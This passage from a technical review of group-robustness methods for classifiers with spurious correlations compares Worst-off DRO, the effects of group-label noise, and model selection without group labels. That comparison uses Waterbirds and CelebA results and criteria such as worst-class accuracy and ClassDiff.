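Sometimes the labelled examples are scattered through the training set, for instance because some people disclosed their gender or race and others did not. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) designed Worst-off DRO for this situation in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. They avoid pseudo-groups because guessing an attribute that someone chose not to disclose may violate that person's privacy, and a wrong guess misrepresents them. The same objection applies to SSA when the spurious attribute is sensitive.

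Worst-off DRO instead considers every way of filling in the missing groups that fits the known facts, and trains against the worst one. Let $\hat g_{ij}$ be the fraction of example $i$ assigned to group $j$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat g\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_j\ \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)}{\sum_i \hat g_{ij}}.$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the assignments that agree with all known labels and give each group a share of the data within $\epsilon$ of its expected share. If the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$, this objective is at least as large as the group DRO objective with complete labels, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the true worst-group loss. The algorithm alternates between assigning groups, adjusting the group weights and updating the network. The assignment step tends to put high-loss examples into small groups that already have a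 large weight.

The guarantee is weak when few labels are available. If the developer estimates the group shares from $K$ labelled examples out of $N$, allowing an error of $\delta$ in the estimate, the true assignment lies in the set with probability at least

$$1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}-2e^{-2K\delta^2}.$$

With 508 labels, $\delta$ must be about 0.06 to bring the last term below 5%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so the allowed error is about five times the group's size. The bound is pessimistic for rare groups, but it gives little assurance about the group that matters most.

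The experiments used group labels for about 10% of the Waterbirds training set and 5% of CelebA's. The table gives accuracy on the minority group that Lokhande and colleagues tracked.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 45% |
| Group DRO on the labelled examples only | 44% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all training labels | 83% | 80% |

Worst-off DRO improves on ERM by only 4 or 5 points and remains far below group DRO with full labels. On Waterbirds, a DRO method without any group labels also reached 65%. Lokhande and colleagues considered only the five settings with the highest overall accuracy and chose the one with the best minority accuracy, which may have lowered the results of all the methods.

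Worst-off DRO used 508 labelled photographs from Waterbirds, about as many as the 532 in each of DFR's balanced subsets. But only five of the 508 came from the smallest group, compared with 133 of the 532. Two methods can therefore use the same number of labels but get very different amounts of information about the worst group. Comparing methods with the same number of labels is fair only if the labelled examples also have the same mix of groups, as they do when every method uses the same validation set.

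### Overfitting to a few labelled examples

Choosing between a few settings only requires the validation set to rank them correctly. A model trained on the same examples can learn their peculiarities, as the 44% in the last table shows. With five labelled waterbirds on land, group DRO trained on the labelled part did 16 points worse than ERM, which used no group labels but trained on all the photographs.

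The strength of this objection depends on how much of the network is trained on the labelled data. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted different parts of the network on the balanced validation set. Refitting the last layer gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Refitting the last block of layers gave 90.7% and 83.0%, and training all layers from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on CelebA when they applied group DRO to 30% of the training data. Updating only the last layer gave 90.4%, and updating the whole network gave 78.3%. On CivilComments, both approaches did equally well.

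Label-tuned methods can also overfit, because they usually choose among many settings. Idrissi and colleagues judged thousands of combinations of settings and epochs on the Waterbirds validation set, whose smallest group has 133 examples. DFR chooses among seven penalty strengths and fits a linear model that the penalty keeps sparse, so it does not obviously depend more on the labels than their search did. Last-layer retraining also seems to work with fewer labels, since CROIS still reached about 88% on both image datasets with a tenth of the validation labels. The optimal-transport method of 2026 worked with about half as many on Waterbirds.

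### Wrong group labels

Errors in the group labels are a more serious problem for retraining. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed what happens when annotators get the class right but record the wrong spurious attribute with probability $p$. Suppose that there are two classes of equal size and that each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. The share that appears to belong to each minority group is then

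$$\tilde\pi=(1-p)\,\pi+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right),$$

and after balancing the groups by their recorded labels, the true share of each minority group is

$$\pi_{\text{balanced}}=\frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\tilde\pi}+\frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac12-\tilde\pi\right)}.$$

Even a small error rate badly contaminates the minority groups because the majority groups are so much larger. If 10,000 labelled examples include 250 in each minority group and 4,750 in each majority group, and 5% of the attributes are wrong, each apparent minority group contains about 238 real members and 238 majority examples. The table applies the formulas to this case.

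| Wrong attribute labels | Real members among apparent minority examples | True share of each minority group after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 32% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 17% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

When $p$ is 50%, the labels carry no information, so balancing doesn't change the proportions. Stromberg and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the last layer's features, that worst-group accuracy falls steadily towards that of ERM as $p$ rises to 50%. Giving small groups more weight, instead of discarding examples from large ones, gives the same result with unlimited data.

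They then added errors to the group labels used for last-layer retraining on real datasets, and compared the results with their own method, RAD-UW, which needs no group labels for training. RAD-UW fits a heavily penalised linear classifier, treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as a minority, and refits the last layer with more weight on them. With clean labels, it was only slightly less accurate than retraining with group labels. On CelebA, it was more accurate by the time 10% of the group labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, the two were equally accurate at 5%, and RAD-UW was more accurate at 10%.

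The errors had little effect on Waterbirds, because its validation set already has balanced backgrounds within each class. In the formula, $\pi=\tfrac14$ gives a balanced share of 25% for any $p$. A researcher who tested DFR only on Waterbirds could therefore wrongly conclude that it tolerates bad labels.

Human annotators can make errors at rates like these. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that up to 40% of human class labels in image data can be wrong, and they expect similar rates for group labels. But their analysis assumes random errors, and some methods may work better with other kinds. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, SSA's predictor misclassified about 7% of blond women as men. Blond women so outnumber blond men in the training set that more than half of the images labelled as blond men would have been of women. SSA still reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group. One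 possible reason is that group DRO keeps raising a group's weight while its loss stays high, whereas balancing fixes the weights in advance.

Wrong labels affect model selection too, but errors that would spoil a balanced training set can still leave the ranking of models unchanged. In the invented example from the first section, model A correctly classified 50% of waterbirds on land and 96% of waterbirds on water, while model C correctly classified 86% and 90%. If half of the photographs labelled as waterbirds on land really show water, A appears to score 73% on that group and C 88%, so C still ranks clearly higher. If only 17% of the labels in that group are right, the scores are 88% and 89%, and a small validation set could easily reverse the order.

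Stromberg and colleagues did not test this, because they tuned every method, including RAD-UW, on a separate half of the validation set with correct group labels. They describe tuning without such a set as an open question.

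## The case for tuning without any group labels

Stromberg and colleagues tested a method that trains without group labels, but they tuned it using correct group labels. The third view of this practice is that such a result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in the situation it is meant for. Developers turn to such a method because nobody has labelled the groups, so they also have to choose its hyperparameters without group labels. The evidence for this view comes mainly from two sets of experiments, which Idrissi and colleagues published in 2021 and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2024.

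### Balancing classes and balancing groups

Idrissi and colleagues wanted to know whether elaborate methods do better than simply balancing the training data. They balanced either the classes or the groups, in one of two ways. Subsampling discards examples at random before training, until every class (or group) is as small as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws the rare ones more often during training. With $K$ classes and $G$ groups, the probability of drawing example $i$ is

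$$p_i=\frac{1}{K\,n_{y_i}}\ \text{(balancing classes)},\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{G\,n_{g_i}}\ \text{(balancing groups)},$$

where $n_{y_i}$ and $n_{g_i}$ are the sizes of the example's class and group. On Waterbirds, group subsampling leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training photographs, 56 from each group. Group reweighting keeps them all but draws each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

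Balancing the classes changes the mix of groups, even though it needs no group labels. Blond men in CelebA belong to the rarer class, so their share of the training examples rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In CivilComments, the share of toxic comments that mention no identity rises from 4.7% to 20.9%. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to 2.5%, but the share of landbirds on water falls from 3.8% to 2.5%.

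The table gives worst-group test accuracy for all seven methods. For every column except the last, Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to select the models. The last column is derived from the average drops they report when selecting by average validation accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, selected by average accuracy |
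|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
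| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

When models are selected using group labels, simple balancing performs about as well as the more elaborate methods. Class reweighting scores 2.1 points more than JTT on average and takes about half the time per epoch. Group subsampling comes within 1.7 points of group DRO and takes 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. Most of the remaining differences are small compared with the noise. The classes in MultiNLI are almost equal in size, so class subsampling removes only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs, yet it scores 2.7 points less than ERM.

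Group DRO's lead of more than 8 points on MultiNLI is too large to be noise. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, where few pairs contain a negation word and a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 pairs, whereas group DRO can increase a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

### Labels for training and labels for selection

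Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels are "most critical for model selection" and matter less in training. Taking the method with the best mean at each level of access shows the size of the difference:

| | Selection by average accuracy | Selection with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels in training | 63.1% (class reweighting) | 76.2% (class reweighting) |
| Group labels in training | 68.4% (group subsampling) | 80.5% (group DRO) |

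Group labels add 12 to 13 points when used for selection and 4 to 5 points when used for training, although training requires several times as many labels. The comparison is a little artificial, because anyone with a group-labelled training set could set part of it aside for selection. The difference also depends on the method. For subsampling, labels help about as much in training as in selection, since group subsampling without labelled selection reaches 68.4% and class subsampling with it reaches 69.6%.

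Methods that use group labels in training still suffer from poor model selection. Group reweighting loses 17.2 points when models are selected by average accuracy, which is more than ERM loses. Group subsampling loses the least, 10.4 points, probably because it depends less on regularisation, so a poor choice of settings does less harm. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak $\ell_2$ penalty and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points and group reweighting lost 12.

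The selection rule can also reverse a comparison. JTT is slightly ahead of ERM when models are selected using group labels, but 3.5 points behind when they are selected by average accuracy. On these averages, a developer without group labels who adopted JTT because of the published comparison would have done better with ERM.

Class reweighting has the best mean among the methods that use no group labels, but its results depend on careful tuning too. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to completion at standard settings with reweighted classes. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the small group in the rarer class, whose few examples are repeated many times during training. Well-timed early stopping seemed to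 prevent the collapse, but a developer without group labels cannot see when it begins. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the good results of Idrissi and colleagues to extensive tuning with group labels, which they say "may be unrealistic".

They also disagree with Idrissi and colleagues' advice to avoid class subsampling. In their experiments, class subsampling worked well on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man. It did badly on Waterbirds, where it discards about 70% of the landbirds on water, a small group in the larger class. Telling which case applies requires knowing something about the groups.

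### Why average accuracy selects biased models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give two reasons why a model with high average validation accuracy tends to be biased. The first is that the validation set usually has the same spurious correlation as the training set, so a model gains little average accuracy by no longer relying on it. If a Waterbirds validation set had the group proportions of the training set, the two minority groups would make up 5% of it. Raising accuracy by 20 points in both would add 1 point to the average, and losing 1.1 points in the two large groups would cancel the gain.

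The other reason is that networks tend to learn simple rules first, and the spurious correlation is often the simplest. To classify the minority groups correctly, a network must later give up part of what it has learned. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this when they trained a network on Waterbirds for 50 epochs. For part of training, accuracy on the minority groups kept rising while majority-group accuracy and average accuracy fell, though both later recovered.

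In their main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped a run when validation accuracy had not risen by more than 0.1 points in five epochs, a common kind of rule. If such a dip lasts longer than five epochs, the developer keeps the network from before the dip, when the network still relied on the background. The evidence for this second mechanism is weaker, since the published curves come from one network on one dataset.

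Both mechanisms favour settings that switch a method off. In LfF, for example, as the hyperparameter $q$ approaches zero, the biased network's loss becomes the ordinary one, so the two networks train in much the same way and all examples get similar weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried seven values of $q$. Selecting by average accuracy gave the smallest, 0.05, on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but the values with the best worst-group test accuracy were 0.75 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

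### The Price of Unawareness

To measure what a method loses in this way, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define its Price of Unawareness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of hyperparameter settings tried, and $f_\gamma$ the model that the method produces with setting $\gamma$. The price is

$$\text{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_\gamma)}{\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_{\hat\gamma})},\qquad \hat\gamma=\arg\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\ \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(f_\gamma).$$

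The ratio is the best worst-group accuracy that any setting reached, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that choosing the setting by average validation accuracy gave the best worst-group accuracy.

They computed the price for ERM, LfF, JTT and MaskTune. MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of each image that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network a little further. In the table, the column for the best setting is approximated by multiplying the two columns before it. The last column is the mean worst-group accuracy over all settings, which is what a developer could expect from picking one at random.

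| Dataset | Method | Selected by average accuracy | Price of Unawareness | Best setting tried | Mean over settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 44.9% | 1.03 | 46% | 27.2% |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 51.1% | 1.32 | 68% | 51.7% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 44.5% | 1.36 | 60% | 49.6% |
| Waterbirds | MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 54% | 46.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 34.8% | 1.01 | 35% | 24.5% |
| CelebA | LfF | 40.0% | 1.68 | 67% | 45.6% |
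| CelebA | JTT | 37.8% | 1.25 | 47% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | MaskTune | 37.0% | 1.07 | 40% | 29.9% |

On Waterbirds, selecting JTT's settings by average accuracy gave 44.5% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the 44.9% from ordinary training (ERM). The best of the 25 settings tried reached about 60%, which is 1.36 times the selected setting's accuracy. JTT could therefore have improved on ERM by about 15 points, but a developer selecting by average accuracy would have trained 25 versions of JTT without improving worst-group accuracy.

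The last column is even less favourable to selection by average accuracy. For LfF and JTT on both datasets, and for MaskTune on Waterbirds, the selected setting did worse than a random one would have done on average, although the difference is negligible for LfF on Waterbirds. But for ERM, selection by average accuracy comes close to the best setting on both datasets, probably because ERM's bad settings, such as a very strong penalty, hurt every group and so lower average accuracy too.

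### Methods with nothing to tune

If the trouble lies in choosing between settings, a method with no settings of its own avoids it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed one called Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB). Like JTT, it trains two networks, but instead of the first network's mistakes at one chosen epoch, it uses the loss of every training example at every epoch:

1. Train a helper network with ERM until it fits the training set, and record each example's loss after every epoch. With $T$ epochs, each example has a history of $T$ numbers.
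2. Within each class, split the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories, using the $k$-means algorithm with $k=2$.
3. Add random copies of examples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged set, with the same learning rate and penalty as for ERM.

Minority examples tend to keep a high loss for longer, so many of them end up in the smaller cluster. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller clusters contained about 41% of the minority examples. TAB raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 55.9%, which is 11 points above ERM and higher than any other method reached when tuned on average accuracy. TAB also beat the other methods without group labels on two sets of coloured digits and on BAR, a set of photographs of people performing actions.

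TAB does not make tuning with labels unnecessary, however. The best settings of JTT and LfF reached about 60% and 68% on Waterbirds, so someone with a labelled validation set could have done better with either than with TAB. On CelebA, TAB reached only 40.0%, which is 5 points above ERM and the same as LfF tuned on average accuracy. Group DRO reached 85.7% with the same kind of network on the same images, so the features needed to recognise blond men were learnable, and most of the shortfall must come from not knowing who the blond men were. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement on CelebA is moderate and suggest that more than two clusters, or histories that also describe image content, might help.

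A developer who does not know the groups may not know whether the data are biased at all, so a method's performance on unbiased data also matters. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with no known spurious correlation, TAB's average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ERM and about 70% for JTT and MaskTune. TAB also takes less time than a search. On one of the digit datasets, a TAB run took at most about 2.5 times as long as an ERM run, while JTT's complete search took 14.8 times as long as TAB.

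MaskTune has almost nothing to tune. It takes a network that has finished ordinary training and computes a heat map for each training image, which estimates how much each region contributed to the prediction. It then hides every region whose heat exceeds a threshold and trains the network on the masked images for one epoch at a low learning rate. If the network has been relying on the background, the mask should cover it and force the network to use the bird. But the mask hides useful features if the network was already relying on the bird, which may be why MaskTune sometimes did worse than ERM in the experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

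A setting fixed in advance was still chosen by the method's designers. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried several thresholds and settled on two standard deviations above the mean heat of the image because it "works better in general", but they do not say by what measure. They also report that more than one epoch, or a higher learning rate, made the network forget useful features. If group labels influenced any of these choices, later users of the method benefit from those labels without having any of their own.

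Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported 78.0% for MaskTune on CelebA, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues obtained 37.0%. A poorly chosen threshold cannot explain the gap, because even the best threshold in the second experiments reached only about 40%. The experiments also differed in network size, number of faces and training details. On Waterbirds, MaskTune's original result of 86.4% comes from a corrected version of the dataset, without mislabelled birds or photographs showing birds of both classes. ERM already reached 80.8% on that version.

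Two proposals from 2026 also use no group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a test for finding minority examples after a network has fitted the whole training set, when the loss no longer separates them from the rest. The network classifies most photographs by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, but has to memorise many of the exceptions, and memorised predictions change more easily when the photograph is altered. Kumar blurs every training photograph and flags those whose prediction changes. In Waterbirds, the test flagged about 70% of the minority photographs, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged photographs belonged to a minority group, but sampling flagged and unflagged photographs equally often within each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same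 procedure reached 85.8% with true group labels.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) leaves the trained network unchanged. It uses gradients to identify bias among the concepts the network represents, and corrects for that bias at prediction time. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of each method with ERM's. Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because the networks and training procedures differ between rows.

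| Method | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, with method | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAB | 44.9% | 55.9% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| MaskTune, original results | 80.8% (corrected version) | 86.4% (corrected version) | 47.2% (from earlier work) | 78.0% |
| MaskTune, rerun by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 44.9% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| Blurring test | 57.3% | 80.8% | not tested | not tested |
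| Gradient method | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.4% | 53.8% |

Kumar's result is the most impressive on Waterbirds, but it comes from a single run on one dataset. Kumar tested only one amount of blur, so nobody has measured how much that setting affects the result. On CelebA, where the shared rule is less dominant, only MaskTune's original result is close to the 80 to 90% that label-tuned methods reach, and the rerun fell far short of it.

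### Objections to the price and the experiments

The Price of Unawareness is useful only alongside a method's accuracy, because a low price does not show that the method is good. TAB has a price of exactly 1, since it has only one setting. A method that failed completely would also have a price of 1. ERM has a price of about 1 on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy there is 35%.

The numerator can also be criticised for using test data. No developer could select a model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. For example, if 25 settings all had a true accuracy of 50% on a worst group with 200 test examples, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 57%. The ratio would then be 1.14 even though the choice of setting made no difference. Methods with more settings will tend to have higher ratios for this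 reason alone, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried 25 settings for JTT but only seven each for LfF and MaskTune. They used test data deliberately, because a small validation set may contain hardly any minority examples, and they describe the numerator as an upper bound on what a method can achieve.

The experiments probably also understate, in some cases, how much worst-group accuracy is lost by tuning without group labels. To save computation, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the learning rate and the $\ell_2$ penalty once, for ERM and by average accuracy, and used the same values for LfF, JTT, MaskTune and TAB. These are the settings that mattered most for group DRO in the 2019 experiments, and Liu and colleagues found that JTT tuned with group labels usually preferred a stronger penalty than JTT tuned on average accuracy. The best JTT setting on CelebA therefore reached a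 worst-group accuracy of only about 47%, which was 1.25 times the accuracy without labelled tuning. Liu and colleagues reported 81.1% with labelled tuning and 40.6% without, a ratio of 2.0.

The experiments' small scale also limits what they show. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 common in this literature, and a 15% subset of CelebA's training set with about 200 blond men. Even group DRO, tuned with group labels, reached only 68.5% on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues report 91.4% for it. Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues also found that average accuracy selects poor settings, and they used larger networks and the full datasets, so that finding doesn't depend on the small scale. The ranking of TAB, JTT and LfF might well change with larger networks and more data.

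*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* selects every model with group labels to ensure "fair and comparable evaluation". Using the same selection rule does remove one source of differences between methods, but it makes the comparison fair only for users who have group labels. The ranking may not hold for other users, as the reversal of JTT and ERM in the results of Idrissi and colleagues shows.

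Selecting models with group labels can be unreliable when the labelled set is small, which gives some support to methods with few settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tuned several methods on validation sets with few minority examples. With a large grid of settings, the search could pick a model that happened to classify those few examples correctly but was still strongly biased. Group DRO and DFR suffered less because they had fewer settings to search. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies algorithms that must perform well on many groups at once, recommends tuning for the overall loss when data are scarce. In its experiments with 260 training points, tuning for the worst group could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning for the overall loss.

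The main weakness of the case against labelled tuning is that it rests almost entirely on selection by average accuracy. A developer without group labels still has class labels and can use them to select by other measures, such as worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found worked surprisingly well. The losses measured by Idrissi and colleagues and by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues may therefore overstate how much a developer loses without group labels.

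## The case for substitutes: class labels and inferred groups

Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, but a developer without group labels can compute other measures from the same validation set. The fourth view of labelled validation sets is that one of these measures can replace worst-group accuracy in model selection. The simplest substitutes need only class labels, while more complex ones use groups inferred from the mistakes of a helper network deliberately trained to be biased. Most of the evidence dates from 2021 to 2023, with a few additions from 2025 and 2026.

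### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest of a model's class accuracies, and each class accuracy is an average over the groups in that class:

$$\text{WCA}(f)=\min_{c}\ \text{Acc}_c(f),\qquad \text{Acc}_c(f)=\sum_{a}s_{a\mid c}\,\text{Acc}_{c,a}(f).$$

Here $s_{a\mid c}$ is the share of class $c$ that has the value $a$ of the spurious attribute. Accuracy on a class is the average of the accuracies on its groups, weighted by these shares, so worst-group accuracy is never higher than worst-class accuracy. A model can do well on every class and still fail a small group, because that group has little weight in the average.

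In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training faces but 5.7% of the blond faces. When the blond class has the lower accuracy, a mistake on a blond man therefore lowers worst-class accuracy nearly seven times as much as it lowers average accuracy. A mistake on a blond woman has the same effect, so worst-class accuracy corrects for the rarity of blond hair but not for the rarity of men among blond people.

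In 2023, Yang and colleagues compared worst-class accuracy with other criteria for choosing when to stop training. They applied each criterion to validation scores they recorded throughout training, using models trained by many different methods. The table shows the average number of points of worst-group test accuracy lost with each criterion, compared with an oracle that chose the best worst-group accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, and the class difference is the gap between them. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains clinical notes, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

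| Dataset | Marked class imbalance | Highest worst-class accuracy | Highest balanced accuracy | Smallest class difference | Highest average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Yes | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | Yes | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
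| MetaShift | No | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy loses least overall, but its advantage over average accuracy comes almost entirely from the four datasets with imbalanced classes. On MetaShift, where a spurious correlation is the only problem, the advantage is 0.4 points. Much of the loss under average accuracy therefore seems to come from neglecting the rare class, which class labels are enough to detect. CelebA has both a rare class and a spurious correlation, and worst-class accuracy loses more there than on any other dataset.

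The table covers only the choice of a stopping point. Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy for complete searches, with 16 random settings per method. Compared with group-labelled selection, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points on average across their datasets.

Better selection did not make the trained models robust, however. On CelebA, the best result without any group labels was 74.1%, from sampling the classes equally often, whereas label-tuned methods reach 80 to 90%. (The worst-class results for ERM, JTT and CVaR DRO that Gourabathina and colleagues published in 2026 match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so they are not independent evidence.)

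### When class accuracies reveal a failing group

Class accuracies are most informative when the classes and the groups are both imbalanced. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1 on land, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds only about 6 to 1 on water. A network that relies on the background when the bird is hard to identify will therefore make more of its mistakes on waterbirds on land. These mistakes lower the accuracy of the waterbird class, where a developer can see them.

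The invented example from the first section shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its 1,000 photographs include 750 landbirds and 250 waterbirds, and the class labels give the following scores:

| Model | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Worst-class accuracy | Class difference | Balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (unknown to the developer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 10.5 | 92.1% | 50% |
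| B | 95.2% | 89.2% | **89.2%** | 6.0 | **92.2%** | 70% |
| C | 90.8% | 89.2% | **89.2%** | **1.6** | 90.0% | **86%** |

Average accuracy would have selected model A. Worst-class accuracy rules out A but does not distinguish B from C, because B's extra correct answers on waterbirds on water offset its mistakes on waterbirds on land. The class difference selects C, the best model, and balanced accuracy selects B.

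All three measures fail if the classes are the same size and the correlation is equally strong in both. Suppose each class has 1,000 photographs, 950 of them on the usual background. A model that uses only the background gets 95% of each class right and has a worst-group accuracy of zero. A second model gets 90% of every group right, and therefore 90% of each class. Worst-class accuracy and balanced accuracy select the first model, and the class difference is zero for both models.

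### Class difference and bias amplification

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, made the class difference the selection rule for a training method called BAM. With $C$ classes, they average the gap over all pairs of classes:

$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{1\le i<j\le C}\bigl|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_j\bigr|.$$

They prove that if no two group accuracies differ by more than $\epsilon$, then ClassDiff is at most $\epsilon$, because each class accuracy is an average of group accuracies. A small ClassDiff is therefore necessary for equal group accuracies, but the example with equal classes shows that it is not sufficient.

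BAM resembles JTT, but it makes the first model more biased. Each training example gets its own adjustable vector $b_i$, which is added to the network's output during the first stage:

$$R_1(\theta,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\bigr).$$

For an example that breaks the spurious correlation, adjusting $b_i$ reduces the loss faster than changing the network does, so the network learns little from it. After $T$ epochs, BAM drops the vectors and collects the training examples the network misclassifies. It then continues training the same network with those examples repeated $\mu$ times.

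The vectors also make the choice of $T$ less important. Without them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 68.9% as the first stage grew from 80 to 120 epochs. With $\lambda=70$, it stayed between 88.5% and 88.8%, so fewer of the candidates are bad and the selection rule can be less precise.

Li and colleagues selected models for BAM and JTT by each rule in turn. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

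| Method | Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM | Group labels | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM | ClassDiff | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| JTT | Group labels | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT | ClassDiff | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

Replacing group labels with ClassDiff lowers performance by at most 3.4 points. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, selecting by average accuracy lowered JTT's performance by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, so ClassDiff appears to recover nearly all of that loss.

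Part of the recovery comes from settings that were not chosen with ClassDiff. Li and colleagues mostly reused learning rates and penalties that Liu and colleagues had selected with group labels, including a strong $\ell_2$ penalty of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Li and colleagues used ClassDiff only to choose the stopping point and the remaining hyperparameters, from short lists. The experiment shows that ClassDiff works within a sensible range of settings, but gives little evidence of whether it could be used to find that range.

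Any rule based on classes also has an advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds and each class's accuracy therefore gives both backgrounds equal weight. A developer whose validation set resembled the training data would not have this advantage. CelebA's validation set has no such balance, and ClassDiff loses most there.

Another weakness is that a useless model can have equal class accuracies. A network that guesses at random between two classes has a ClassDiff close to zero, although its worst-class accuracy is only about 50%. Li and colleagues had a similar problem on Waterbirds, where ClassDiff fluctuated abnormally after about 30 epochs and the network was no longer learning anything useful, so they ignored results where ClassDiff changed by more than 10 points from one epoch to the next.

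To test whether ClassDiff depends on the proportions of the standard datasets, they also built new versions of Waterbirds and of a set of vehicle pictures joined to digits, with various class and group sizes. In every run, worst-group accuracy was higher when ClassDiff was lower, even when the classes were equal in size. One version had 1,800 photographs in each majority group and 200 in each minority group, which is close to the case where class measures should fail. ClassDiff still worked there, apparently because real networks seldom make equally many mistakes in both classes. But every run used BAM, whose second stage puts heavy weight on misclassified examples, so the result may not hold for models trained in other ways.

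### Groups from the mistakes of a helper

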